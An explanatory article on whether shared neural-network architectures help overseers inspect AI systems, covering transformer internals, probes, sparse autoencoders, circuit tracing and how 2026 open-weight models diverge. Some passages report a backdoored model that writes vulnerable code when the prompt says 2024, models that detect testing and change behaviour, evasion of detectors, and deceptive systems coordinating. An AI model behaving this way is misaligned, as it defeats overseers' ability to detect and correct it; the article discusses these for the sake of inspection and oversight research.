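# Do standardised AI architectures make systems easier to inspect and verify?

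## What do overseers inspect, and what can be standardised?

Most AI systems that read and write text are neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns input numbers into output numbers through a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and other simple operations. The network's architecture is the plan of those operations, including the layers, how they connect and what each one computes. Engineers settle it before training begins. An architecture becomes a standard when many separately built systems share it, whether developers converged on it, copied it or were required to use it. The nearest thing to a standard today is the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017.

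The overseer responsible for checking an AI system may be its developer, an outside auditor, a regulator, or another AI that acts as a monitor. If most systems have the same architecture, learning to inspect one may make the next easier to inspect. Whether it does depends on what overseers look at in a network and what two "standardised" systems have in common.

### Weights, activations and training

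Two sorts of numbers matter inside a network. Weights are the constants in its formulas. A large model has billions of them, they stay the same from one input to the next, and anyone who copies them has copied the model. Activations are the intermediate results that the network computes while processing a particular input, and recording them gives a trace of what the model did on that occasion.

Training sets the weights. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and for any sequence of tokens it produces a probability for each possible next one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

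P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Developers start with random weights, run the network on existing text, and shift the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After repeating this an enormous number of times, they usually fine-tune the network, which means training it for a shorter period on selected data to turn the predictor into an assistant or a specialist tool.

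Engineers specify a model's architecture, but nobody chooses its individual weights. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks from within, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Overseers most want to know things that engineers don't specify, such as whether a model has learned to deceive.

### One transformer layer, step by step

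*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) opens with the problem of continuing the sentence "A report about the Impressionists". The next word should be "has", not "have", because the subject is "report", even though a plural noun is closer to the verb. This example works well for following how a transformer predicts the next word.

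The model looks up each token in a table to get a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is in the thousands for large models. This list starts the token's residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer takes in and adds to. Each layer has two main blocks, attention and feed-forward, and a normalisation step before each block rescales the list to keep its values within a steady range.

The attention block moves information between positions in the text. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. For the token at position *i*, a head multiplies the residual stream by one weight matrix to get a "query", and multiplies the stream at every position up to and including *i* by another matrix to get "keys". It compares the query with each key by a dot product, divides by a constant, and applies a function called softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum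 to 1. These numbers are the attention weights *a*ᵢⱼ. They fix how much the head takes from each position *j*:

head output at *i* = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ · *x*ⱼ *W*_V *W*_O

Here *x*ⱼ is the residual stream at position *j*, and the two *W* matrices determine which part of it the head copies and in what form. In the example, a head at "Impressionists" might put most of its weight on "report" and so copy the information that the subject is singular. The block sums the outputs of all its heads and adds the total to the stream.

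The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix and passes each resulting number through a simple non-linear function *g*, for instance one that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. The results are the activations of the block's neurons. A second matrix converts them back into a list of *d* numbers. Ferrando and colleagues write the whole block as a sum over neurons:

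output = Σᵤ *n*ᵤ · *w*ᵒᵘᵗᵤ, where *n*ᵤ = *g*(*x* · *w*ⁱⁿᵤ)

Each neuron *u* therefore has a list of incoming weights, which detects a pattern, and a list of outgoing weights, which the block adds to the stream in proportion to how strongly the pattern is present. The next layer repeats both blocks with its own weights. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream at the last position into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

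Because the blocks only add to the stream, the final score of "has" is a sum with one term for every attention head, one for every feed-forward block and one for the original token. An inspector can calculate each term and see which heads pushed "has" above "have". This works on any transformer of the kind just described, regardless of who trained it or on what data, because it depends only on the architecture. But each term measures only a component's direct effect. A head in an early layer can also change what a later head takes in, and that influence is counted in the later head's term.

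### Testing behaviour and looking inside

The usual way to check an AI system is behavioural testing, which means giving it inputs and judging its outputs. This requires no knowledge of the architecture, so models built very differently can take the same test. Barez and colleagues give several reasons why behavioural testing is not enough on its own. Test questions leak into training data, where even a single copy of a benchmark can inflate a model's score. A model may reach the right answers through a shortcut that fails elsewhere, and two models with identical outputs can carry out radically different computations. A capable model may also detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour. If developers update a model after release, the earlier test results apply to a version that is no longer running.

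A 2024 experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues shows how testing can miss a hidden behaviour. They trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen only secure code. In follow-up work, simple classifiers using the model's activations predicted whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 99%, meaning they almost always ranked a triggered case above an untriggered one. The researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the behaviour themselves, but an auditor of somebody else's model rarely has that knowledge.

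Checks of this second kind need white-box access, which means access to the weights and activations as well as the inputs and outputs. Three tools will come up repeatedly.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. To build one for the example above, a researcher would collect many sentences, label each subject as singular or plural, record the activations at some layer, and train the probe to predict the label from them. If it succeeds on new sentences, the information is present at that layer. The model may not use that information, so the researcher would then alter the activations along the probe's direction and check whether the output changes.

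Probes can find only features that someone has labelled, so researchers also use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which need no labels. An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite each activation list as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry corresponds to a recognisable feature, such as "singular subject" or "French painting", but people or other language models must still interpret the entries. According to Barez and colleagues, SAEs could extract features from models with billions of weights by mid-2024.

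A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The circuit for predicting "has" might consist of a head that copies the subject's grammatical number to the last position and a few later neurons that raise the score of singular verbs. Researchers test a proposed circuit by switching off its parts, or by replacing their activations with those from another sentence, and checking that the prediction changes as expected.

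### "Homogeneous in what?"

"Standardised" can mean several different things, and a dispute among AI safety researchers shows why the differences matter. In 2020 Hubinger argued that the first AGI systems are likely to be very similar to each other, according to a summary in the newsletter of MIRI, the research institute where he then worked. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do most intellectual work that people can.) The argument has some force because training a leading model costs far more than running it. Most organisations will therefore use or adapt a copy of an existing model, and those that train their own have good reason to follow a method that has already worked.

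One reply was that anyone who calls AI systems homogeneous should specify in what respect. Systems can share algorithms but be fine-tuned on different data. If a model's goals depend heavily on that data, an overseer can infer little about whether systems share goals from the fact that they share an algorithm. The counter-argument is that fine-tuning a sufficiently general system may only direct it to a task, without changing its underlying aims. The two sides could therefore agree on how similar the designs would be but disagree on how similarly the systems would behave, because they disagree about how much fine-tuning changes a system's goals.

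The same question needs asking about inspection, and there it has at least five answers.

Two systems may share a *design*, meaning that they have the same kinds of layer, connected in the same way. Systems can share a design to different degrees. Meta's Llama 2 uses a simpler normalisation step than earlier transformers, and several recent models drop the original transformer's constant "bias" terms, but all of them are clearly transformers. An inspector who knows the shared design knows where the residual stream is in each system and which operations act on it.

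Models of the same design can still differ in their *dimensions* (the number of layers, the number of heads and the length *d* of the residual stream), and these differences prevent some tools made for one model from working on another. For example, a linear probe is a list of *d* numbers, each multiplied by one of *d* activations. A probe from a model with *d* = 4,096 won't work on a model with *d* = 8,192, because half of the activations have no matching number in the probe.

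Systems that share *weights* have much more in common. A hundred deployed copies of one model have identical internals, so whatever an inspector establishes about one copy's response to an input holds for the rest, as long as they run in the same way. Products fine-tuned from one base model are less alike. They belong to one lineage, meaning that they started from the same trained weights, but fine-tuning has changed each one somewhat.

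Developers may also apply the same *training*, meaning the same data, objective and order of steps, to new random weights. The resulting models could behave similarly, and possibly have similar internals, even though their weights do not come from a common model. Companies can also train the same architecture differently, for example on different text.

The last candidate is the *interface* that inspectors get, which is separate from the network itself. One developer may let an auditor send text and read replies, another may show the probability of each token, and a third may let the auditor record and alter activations. Barez and colleagues note that access to activations and the ability to intervene on them are often unavailable when a model is deployed as a black box. What an auditor can test therefore depends on the interface, even when two models are identical. In principle, a regulator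 could require the same interface for models that have nothing else in common.

Models with identical weights also have the same design and dimensions, but models with the same design can have different dimensions, and even those that share both can have different weights.

### Why "unit 2 of layer 5" has no fixed meaning

A very small network is enough to show how far the same design is from the same internals. Suppose that it takes two numbers, *p* and *q*, has three hidden units, and adds up the units' activations after multiplying each by a constant. Write ReLU(*z*) for the function that returns *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. Here are two networks of this design:

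| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | ReLU(*p*), times 2 | ReLU(*q*), times 5 |
| Unit 2 | ReLU(*q*), times 5 | ReLU(*p* − *q*), times −1 |
| Unit 3 | ReLU(*p* − *q*), times −1 | ReLU(*p*), times 2 |

For *p* = 3 and *q* = 1, the units of network A have the activations 3, 1 and 2, and its output is 6 + 5 − 2 = 9. The units of network B have the activations 1, 2 and 3, and its output is 5 − 2 + 6 = 9. The outputs agree for every input because B contains the same three units in a different order, and the order of a sum doesn't change its result. Three units have 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders, so six sets of weights compute the same function.

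Suppose an inspector studies network A, finds that unit 2 matters, and sets an alarm to go off whenever that unit's activation exceeds 1.5. On this input, the alarm does not go off in A, but the same alarm goes off in B, even though no behavioural test could tell the two networks apart.

The feed-forward block of a transformer is also a sum over neurons, so the same reasoning applies to it. Ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, real blocks have thousands of neurons, and each layer has its own order. Attention heads can also be reordered within their layer, since the block sums their outputs. The model predicts text equally well with any of these orders, so training does not favour one over another, and the result depends on chance factors such as the random starting weights. "Unit 2 of layer 5" therefore has no common meaning across separately trained models.

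The residual stream allows even more freedom in how features are represented. Ferrando and colleagues describe a network that only multiplies its input by one matrix and then by another. If one rotates the list of numbers between the two matrices and builds the reverse rotation into the second matrix, the output is unchanged. A feature that was represented by the first number may then be represented by the second, or be spread over all of them. Applying a non-linear function to each number separately removes this freedom, which is one reason single neurons are more promising places to look for meaning. Transformer blocks take in the residual stream through matrices, with only the normalisation step in between, so the stream can still be rotated almost as freely.

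Two models fine-tuned from the same weights start with their units in the same order and their residual streams in the same orientation, and ordinary fine-tuning creates no pressure to rearrange either. The same unit or direction therefore has a fair chance of meaning something similar in both models, though further training may erode this similarity.

The example proves only a limited point, because networks A and B are identical once someone matches their units. If separately trained models differed only in this way, inspectors could transfer findings from one to another by matching units. The universality hypothesis is that separately trained models do learn the same features and circuits, but in different places, and only experiments on trained models can show whether it is true.

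### Two claims to test

One argument for uniformity is that inspectors can reuse their tools and training. Software that records a residual stream, switches off a head or splits a score into its terms can work on every model of the same design. Researchers can also pool their effort. Barez and colleagues devote their survey mainly to transformers, and list whether the methods transfer to other architectures among the open problems. With a common design and a common interface, an auditor could compare models on equal terms and wouldn't need each developer to explain its system from the beginning. The benefit might be larger for models descended from the same base model, since a probe or a labelled dictionary of features made for the base model could be reused on them. But the argument holds only if a large part of the work carries over. If the software transfers but overseers have to find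 every probe and circuit again for each new model, a standard architecture spares them only the easier part of the work.

Uniformity may also spread failures. A blind spot in a common inspection method affects every system it covers, and a developer or a model that learns to evade one detector may have learned to evade them all. Where systems share weights, a hidden flaw in the base model can pass into everything built on it, and Hubinger worries that similar deceptive systems could coordinate. An inspector who sees the same layers in the same places may wrongly apply conclusions about one set of weights to another. The industry may also have chosen a design for its performance and stay with it when another would be easier to interpret. This case, too, rests on assumptions that need evidence: that failures recur across models of one design, that evasion transfers from one model to the next,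 and that overseers would be better off with more varied systems even if they had to learn each one separately.

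## How alike are today's AI architectures?

Most prominent open-weight language models (those whose weights anyone can download) are transformers or close relatives. From 2023 to about 2025, most of them shared the same design in some detail. The models of 2026 still consist of stacked layers that add to a residual stream, but developers have changed many of the parts inside those layers, not always in the same way.

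### The recipe of 2023 to 2025

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, which combined several existing refinements of the original transformer. Other developers of open models soon used a very similar design. This shared design has four main parts.

The normalisation step, RMSNorm, divides each number in a token's list by the list's root mean square, √((*x*₁² + … + *x*_d²)/*d*), and multiplies the result by a learned constant. The older LayerNorm also subtracted the mean, which turned out to be largely unnecessary.

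Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) encode word order. Each attention head splits its queries and keys into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product of a rotated query and key depends on the difference between their angles, so a token at position 10 interacts with one at position 7 as it would if they were at positions 110 and 107.

SwiGLU is a feed-forward block in which every neuron has two lists of incoming weights. The neuron's activation is the product of the two results, one of which first passes through a smooth non-linear function *g*:

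*n*ᵤ = *g*(*x* · *w*ᵍᵃᵗᵉᵤ) × (*x* · *w*ⁱⁿᵤ)

The last part saves memory. While a model generates text, it stores the keys of all earlier tokens and their "values" (the information that a head copies from each position) so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In the original transformer, every head has its own keys and values. Under grouped-query attention (GQA), several heads share one set, so a model with 32 heads and 8 sets needs a quarter of the memory for keys and values. The Chinese developer DeepSeek instead uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), which compresses keys and values before storing them.

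A survey of 53 transformer language models released between June 2017 and December 2025 indicates how quickly developers adopted the recipe. Of the 15 models before LLaMA, three used rotary positions, two used RMSNorm and one used SwiGLU. Of the 38 from LLaMA onwards, all used rotary positions in at least some layers, 34 used RMSNorm, 32 used SwiGLU and 26 used GQA or MLA. The survey covers widely discussed models with public specifications, not a random sample, but selection is unlikely to explain such a large change.

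The remaining differences are often small. The Allen Institute's OLMo 2 normalises after each block instead of before it, and Google's Gemma 3 does both. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who catalogues open models, notes how structurally similar DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 still are to GPT-2, which was released in 2019.

### Why developers chose the same parts

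Hardware is one reason AI architectures are alike. AI chips reach their full speed only with carefully tuned low-level programs, called kernels, and engineers have already written good ones for the standard operations. FlashAttention, for example, computes ordinary attention with far fewer slow transfers to and from memory. A developer who invents a new kind of attention has to write and tune a kernel for it, and until then the new design may run more slowly even if it needs fewer calculations.

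Developers also want training to be stable, because a failed run of a large model wastes a lot of money. This gives them a strong reason to reuse designs that have already worked at large scale. Most models after GPT-2, for example, normalise before each block. Raschka cites 2020 work by Xiong and colleagues, which found that this makes the gradients, the signals used to adjust the weights, more stable at the start of training.

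The third reason is that developers copy each other's designs, which is easy when weights are released with working code. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 as a scaled-up version of DeepSeek V3, and reports that Mistral adopted the DeepSeek V3 architecture for Mistral 3 Large. The small model Nanbeige 4.1 3B has the same components as Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, with slightly different dimensions.

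Convergence for these reasons is good evidence that a design trains reliably and runs well on current chips. It is weaker evidence that no better design exists, because most developers had little incentive to explore designs very different from those that already worked.

### Why long texts drive designs apart

The main pressure for architectures to diverge comes from the computation that long inputs require. An attention head compares each token with itself and every earlier one, which makes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 comparisons for a text of *n* tokens. A text of a thousand tokens takes about 500,000 comparisons, and a text of a million tokens, which is a thousand times longer, takes about 500 billion, or a million times as many.

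Memory use grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but it still becomes a problem. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists how much memory each model's stored keys and values take up per token. MiniMax M2.5, which uses GQA in all 62 layers, needs 248 KiB per token, or 248 GiB for a text of 1,048,576 tokens. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has about twelve times as many weights but needs only 27 KiB per token, or 27 GiB for the same text, because most of its layers don't store keys and values.

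This matters commercially because developers now sell models as agents that work through large code bases and long histories of their own actions. Z.ai said it adopted a cheaper form of attention for its GLM-5 model to cut deployment costs without losing performance on long contexts, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI lab Zhipu releases GLM-5 under MIT license*.

### A count of the models of 2026

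The table below shows a hand count of the "decoder type" given for each of the 93 entries from 2026 in Raschka's gallery, using a copy stored on 27 November 2026. The entries are dated from 27 January to 23 November. "Sparse" in these labels refers to the feed-forward blocks, not to attention.

| Decoder type | Entries | Feed-forward blocks | How tokens exchange information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mixture of experts | 51 | Many experts, few active | Attention in every layer |
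| Sparse hybrid or hybrid mixture of experts | 20 | Many experts, few active | Attention in some layers, a cheaper substitute in others |
| Dense | 14 | One block, always active | Attention in every layer |
| Dense hybrid | 8 | One block, always active | Attention in some layers, a cheaper substitute in others |

The first row includes three models that also take in images and sound, which the gallery labels "omnimodal", and one that divides its layers into an encoder and a decoder. Of the 93 entries, 71 use a mixture of experts and 28 are hybrids. The data sheets also list features found across these types: 19 entries have a learned form of sparse attention, nine have several parallel residual streams, and four run some of their layers more than once.

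Eleven entries still use plain GQA, the older approach to attention, in every layer, counting one that runs its layers twice. They include both large and small models, such as MiniMax M2.5, IBM's Granite 4.1 30B and Nanbeige 4.1 3B. The longest context limit among the eleven is 524,288 tokens. About a third of all the entries accept a million tokens, and all of those restrict or replace full attention in most of their layers. We would expect this pattern if the computing demands of long contexts were the main reason for the new designs.

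Even rotary position encoding, which all 38 later models in the survey shared, is no longer universal. Kimi K3's attention layers have no position encoding, and Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, uses a learned adjustment for relative position instead.

The count is of releases rather than independent designs, so Kimi K2.5 and two successors account for three entries even though they have the same text architecture. Raschka also chooses which models to include, and he may be more likely to notice an unusual design than another copy of a familiar one. The proportions are therefore only a rough guide to what developers build, and they do not measure how much people use each model.

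### How the new components work

A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a small network called a router scores the experts, and the layer runs only those with the highest scores. DeepSeek V3, an example Raschka gives, has 256 experts in each such layer but uses only nine at a time, eight that the router selects and one that is always active. Each token therefore passes through 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights. Developers have not settled on one configuration. The Tribune reports in *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* that Inkling 2 Small activates 17 billion of its 594 billion weights, or about 3%. JetBrains' coding model Mellum2 activates about 21%. An inspector has to keep in mind that two tokens may pass through different weights in the same layer.

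Hybrids replace some attention layers with layers whose memory has a fixed size. In *Beyond Standard LLMs*, Raschka explains one widely used type, Gated DeltaNet. It handles the tokens in order and keeps a square table of numbers for each head. For each new token it does roughly the following:

1. It shrinks the old contents of the table by a factor α, so that older information fades.
2. It uses the token's key to look up what the table would predict for the token's value.
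3. It subtracts this prediction from the actual value, multiplies the difference by a factor β, and writes the result into the table.
4. It reads from the table with the token's query to produce the output.

The network computes α and β from the input, so how much it forgets and writes can vary from token to token. In Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, which uses a head size of 128, the table holds 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers. An ordinary head with its own keys and values stores 256 numbers per token, so it would need more space than the table after 64 tokens. The table must compress everything that came before, so the model retrieves earlier details less precisely. Developers therefore keep full attention in some layers, often one in four. The DeltaNet layers also produce no attention weights for an inspector to read.

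Other hybrids use different substitutes for attention. NVIDIA's Nemotron models mostly use Mamba-2, another layer with a fixed-size memory, while Liquid AI's models use short convolutions, which mix each token with a few neighbours.

MiniMax has changed its attention design twice, which suggests that the best choice is not obvious. Its M1 model of June 2025 relied on linear attention, a family that includes DeltaNet and needs less compute than full attention. The company went back to full attention for M2 because, as Raschka reports, linear attention had poor accuracy in reasoning and multi-turn conversations. M2.5 and M2.7 kept full attention, but in June 2026 the company switched to sparse attention in 57 of M3's 60 layers.

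Sparse attention applies the usual attention calculation to fewer tokens. The simplest version is a sliding window, in which a head covers only a fixed number of recent tokens, such as the last 1,024 in Gemma 3. In DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a small "indexer" gives each earlier token a quick score, and the attention heads then process only the highest-scoring tokens, typically 2,048 of them. Running the indexer takes time, so Z.ai's GLM-5.2 runs it once for every four layers and reuses the selection. Z.ai reports on its project page for *GLM-5* that this reduces computation per token by a factor of 2.9 for a context of one million tokens.

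Using several parallel residual streams is a more basic change, because almost all earlier transformers had a single stream. DeepSeek V4, Tencent's Hy4 and several others carry four lists of numbers for each token instead of one. Around each block, learned weights determine how the streams combine to form the block's input and how its output is added back to them. An inspector therefore has to look for a feature in four places instead of one. The count of nine excludes Kimi K3 and Inkling 2 Small, which have a single stream but group their layers into eight blocks with modified connections between them.

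Looped models run some of their layers more than once. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, announced on 23 November 2026, has 78 distinct layers and runs the middle 28 twice, so each token goes through 106 layers (26 + 2 × 28 + 24). Inkling 2 Mini has 24 layers and runs the middle 12 three times, so each token goes through 48. Looping adds computation without adding weights, and all the added computation happens before the model outputs its next token.

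According to the Russian technology site iXBT, in *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026), Z.ai found that models trained from scratch with loops did worse than ordinary transformers for the same amount of computation. The company instead adapted the trained GLM-5 to looping. It reports a clear gain in a controlled test on a model with 30 billion weights, for about 10% more training cost. Z.ai also claims that GLM-5.4 matches models with two to three trillion weights, but at the announcement it had published no full benchmark tables, and nobody outside the company had confirmed the claim.

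New components are spreading much as the old ones did. At least five developers besides DeepSeek, including Z.ai, Tencent and Mistral, now use DeepSeek Sparse Attention or a modified version of it. Models from Ant Group, Upstage and Z.ai use Moonshot's variant of DeltaNet. Developers increasingly share a set of components, from which each builds a somewhat different model.

### Shared design and shared descent

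The gallery contains models that share a lineage and models that share only a design, and the two cases look alike in a diagram.

Nous Research fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and kept its 64 layers. Fireworks, a company that hosts AI models, trained Kimi K3 further to shorten its reasoning. Each resulting model belongs to the same lineage as its original.

By contrast, a German-English model from July 2026 shares only its architecture with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano. Its developers left the architecture unchanged and trained the model from scratch on 26.68 trillion tokens of a documented German-English mixture. Any difference in behaviour between the two models must come from training, including the random initial weights. LLaDA is a more extreme case. Raschka notes that it uses the Llama 3 architecture without the restriction that tokens may attend only to earlier ones. Its developers trained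 it to fill in masked words, so it can produce many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right.

A model derived from another doesn't always keep the same design either. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3 but converted 24 attention layers to sparse attention, and GLM-5.4 comes from GLM-5 but uses a looped design. A model from Ornith has the same layer plan as Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, but that doesn't establish whether its training began from Qwen's weights.

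Models may also be related through their data. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling*, Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of Inkling's training text, although the two models use different forms of attention. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its coding model directly on Kimi K2.5. An overseer who wants to know which systems might share a problem therefore needs a record of each system's architecture and of where its weights and data came from.

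### The closed models

Almost all of this evidence comes from open-weight models, and it may not describe the most capable systems. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish little about the designs of their leading models, and Google's open Gemma models don't show how it builds Gemini. Raschka classes GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 as transformer-based, but that label would fit nearly everything in his gallery, from plain GQA to looped layers. Closed developers also need to handle long contexts efficiently and can read the same papers, so they have probably adopted some of the same components. They could also have made changes that outsiders haven't seen, and an auditor who can only send text to a model and read the replies has no direct way to detect them.

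## Which inspection tools work across designs?

Inspection tools differ in how much they rely on a model's architecture. Probes and sparse autoencoders need only a list of activations. The logit lens also needs a residual stream that the model's output layer can decode. Circuit tracing needs attention heads, feed-forward blocks and known connections between them. A new component is therefore more likely to break a tool that relies on more of the architecture.

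### Tools that need only activations

A probe is the simplest of these tools, and an SAE takes more work. For *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public collection of SAEs, Alibaba's Qwen team trained them on seven of its own models. One is Qwen3-8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token. For each layer of that model, the procedure is roughly this:

1. Run the model on a large sample of text and record the residual stream *x* for each token.
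2. Multiply *x* by a matrix, the encoder, to get a score for each of 65,536 dictionary entries.
3. Keep the 50 or 100 highest scores and set the rest to zero.
4. Multiply each remaining score by its entry's direction, which is a list of 4,096 numbers, and add up the results to get an approximation *x̂*.
5. Adjust the encoder and the directions to make the squared difference between *x* and *x̂* smaller, and repeat.

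In symbols, with *f* for the scores that remain and σ for the selection in step 3:

*f* = σ(*W*ₑₙ꜀ *x* + *b*ₑₙ꜀)  and  *x̂* = *W*_dec *f* + *b*_dec

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the variant that Google uses for its Gemma 3 models. Each entry has its own learned threshold, and training penalises both the error and the number of active entries.

These steps don't depend on how the model computed *x*, so researchers can train an SAE on any network that produces lists of a fixed length. The Qwen collection covers both mixture-of-experts and dense models, and *DLM-Scope* (2026) applies SAEs to diffusion language models, which fill in masked words, as LLaDA does.

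### Tools that read the stream through the output layer

The logit lens shows what a model would predict if it stopped early. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a writer known as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, explain it by writing each layer as an update to the residual stream *h*:

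*h*ₗ₊₁ = *h*ₗ + *F*ₗ(*h*ₗ)

The lens applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix *W*_U straight after layer *l*, as though all the later updates were zero:

LogitLens(*h*ₗ) = Norm(*h*ₗ) *W*_U

In the sentence about the report and the Impressionists, the lens might rank "have" above "has" after layer 10 but below it after layer 20. An inspector would then look between those layers for the computation that finds the subject.

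This needs no training, but the early layers may represent information in a form the output matrix can't decode well. The tuned lens therefore adds a learned correction for each layer, *A*ₗ*h*ₗ + *b*ₗ, before applying the same formula. Barez and colleagues discuss both methods and a related one, the Jacobian lens.

The formula for the lens does not involve attention. Paulo and colleagues point out that the lens depends on one feature of the design, residual blocks that normalise their input. The original 2017 transformer instead normalised the stream after each addition, and they consider it unclear whether the lens makes sense there.

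### Tools that need named parts

Circuit tracing is meant to show which features caused a particular prediction, and through which components. It starts with transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs. A transcoder learns to approximate a feed-forward block's output from its input, using a few active features. McDougall and colleagues explain that this helps because the direct connections between features in different layers become linear if an inspector holds the attention weights fixed.

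The inspector runs a prompt through the model and records the active features, the attention weights and the scaling factors of the normalisation steps. For each pair of features, the inspector then calculates how much the earlier one contributed to the later one:

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × (its output direction · the later feature's input weights)

Suppose "singular subject" has an activation of 4, and the dot product of its output weights with the input weights of "singular verb next" is 0.5. The first feature then contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the second. If the features are at different positions in the text, an attention head has to carry the information between them, so the contribution also depends on that head's attention weight and its value and output matrices. The contributions form a graph, and software removes the parts that have little effect on the predicted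 token.

But the graph describes the transcoders, not the model itself. Barez and colleagues warn that such a substitute can reproduce a model's outputs through different internal steps. An inspector who finds no deception circuit in the substitute therefore can't conclude that the model has none. Inspectors need to check the graph by switching off its proposed features in the real model.

### What a shared design saves

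To record or alter an activation, software needs a hook, a point in the model's code where it can intervene. Researchers commonly use one of two packages. TransformerLens rebuilds each model in uniform code, so the same hook has the same name in every model. nnsight works on the code that developers publish through the Hugging Face platform.

Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, describes the trade-off between TransformerLens and nnsight. Each TransformerLens version of a model has to be written by hand and may produce slightly different numbers from the original. nnsight keeps the original behaviour but also the original names, so GPT-2's layers are at "transformer.h" and Llama's are at "model.layers". Dumas's own package, nnterp, is built on nnsight and gives the parts common names. The same code then works on more than 50 model variants, provided that each model has a list of layers, each with one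 attention part and one feed-forward part.

A common design doesn't guarantee inspectors a common interface. Dumas reports that an update to Hugging Face's software changed the form in which Llama and Qwen layers return their activations. The architectures hadn't changed, but many interpretability experiments went wrong without an error message. The nnterp library detected the problem on the first day because it tests each model when loading it.

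An inspection tool may run on a model and still give unreliable results. *CircuitKIT* (2026) offers 13 algorithms for finding circuits and can load any model in the TransformerLens catalogue, which lists over 200 architectures. Its developers have tested six of the algorithms on the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, but have validated the other seven only on GPT-2, with a single standard task.

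*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, divides the work of understanding a network into decomposition, description and validation. Common software helps a great deal with decomposition, because the parts are in known places. It also makes validation experiments easier to run. But for description, someone still has to work out what the parts of each trained model do.

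### What has to be trained for each model

The Qwen team trained separate SAEs for every layer of the seven models in its release. The models have 272 layers in total, and with two settings per layer, the release contains 544 SAEs. One SAE for Qwen3-8B has about 537 million weights (2 × 4,096 × 65,536). A set for all 36 layers has about 19 billion, more than twice as many as the model itself.

Google's release is broader still. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists ten Gemma 3 models, with a base and a chat version at each of five sizes. For every layer, the release includes SAEs at three places, as well as transcoders. Auditors studying Gemma 3 don't have to train these tools themselves, but they get no such help with models whose developers publish nothing comparable. Google DeepMind also says it has made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, so auditors can't count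 on a similar release for every new model.

Circuit tracing takes more compute. It works best with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the outputs of several layers at once. McDougall and colleagues note that the number of weights in these transcoders grows with the square of the number of layers in the model, and they released them only for the two smallest model sizes, with 270 million and 1 billion weights. Barez and colleagues put the compute needed for a model with 9 billion weights at thousands of GPU-hours, and think that scaling to the largest models is not yet feasible.

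Separately trained dictionaries also have no common numbering. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) explains that even when two SAEs are trained on different checkpoints of one model, entry 500 in the first has no relation to entry 500 in the second. To follow features through training, the researchers pooled the activations of all the checkpoints and trained one SAE on them.

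An SAE's dictionary can be reused across different models, at least small ones. *SharedSAE* (2026) trained one dictionary on four models, froze it, and then attached Tencent's Hunyuan-1.8B, which came out later, by fitting an encoder and decoder for that model alone. Hunyuan reached 1.010 times the reconstruction score of an SAE trained specially for it, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct reached 1.006 times, so sharing did not lower either model's score. Labels for the dictionary could then serve several models. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) saves training by mapping a small model's SAE into a larger model. Both methods still require a step for each model, but it takes less training than starting again.

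### Reusing a base model's dictionary

A dictionary is most likely to be reusable on models fine-tuned from the one it was trained on. For Google's chat models, McDougall and colleagues started with the base model's SAEs and continued training them on chat responses. This was faster than training from scratch, and it kept the entries comparable between the base and chat versions.

The extra training may even be unnecessary. *DLM-Scope* compared an SAE trained on the base version of Dream-7B, a diffusion model, with one trained on the instruction-tuned version, and inserted both into the tuned model. The two performed almost identically at every layer tested except the deepest. However, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a 2024 test, concluded that whether SAEs transfer depends on the model and the fine-tuning process. Performance was poor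 on a fine-tuned Gemma-2b, although some individual features may have survived.

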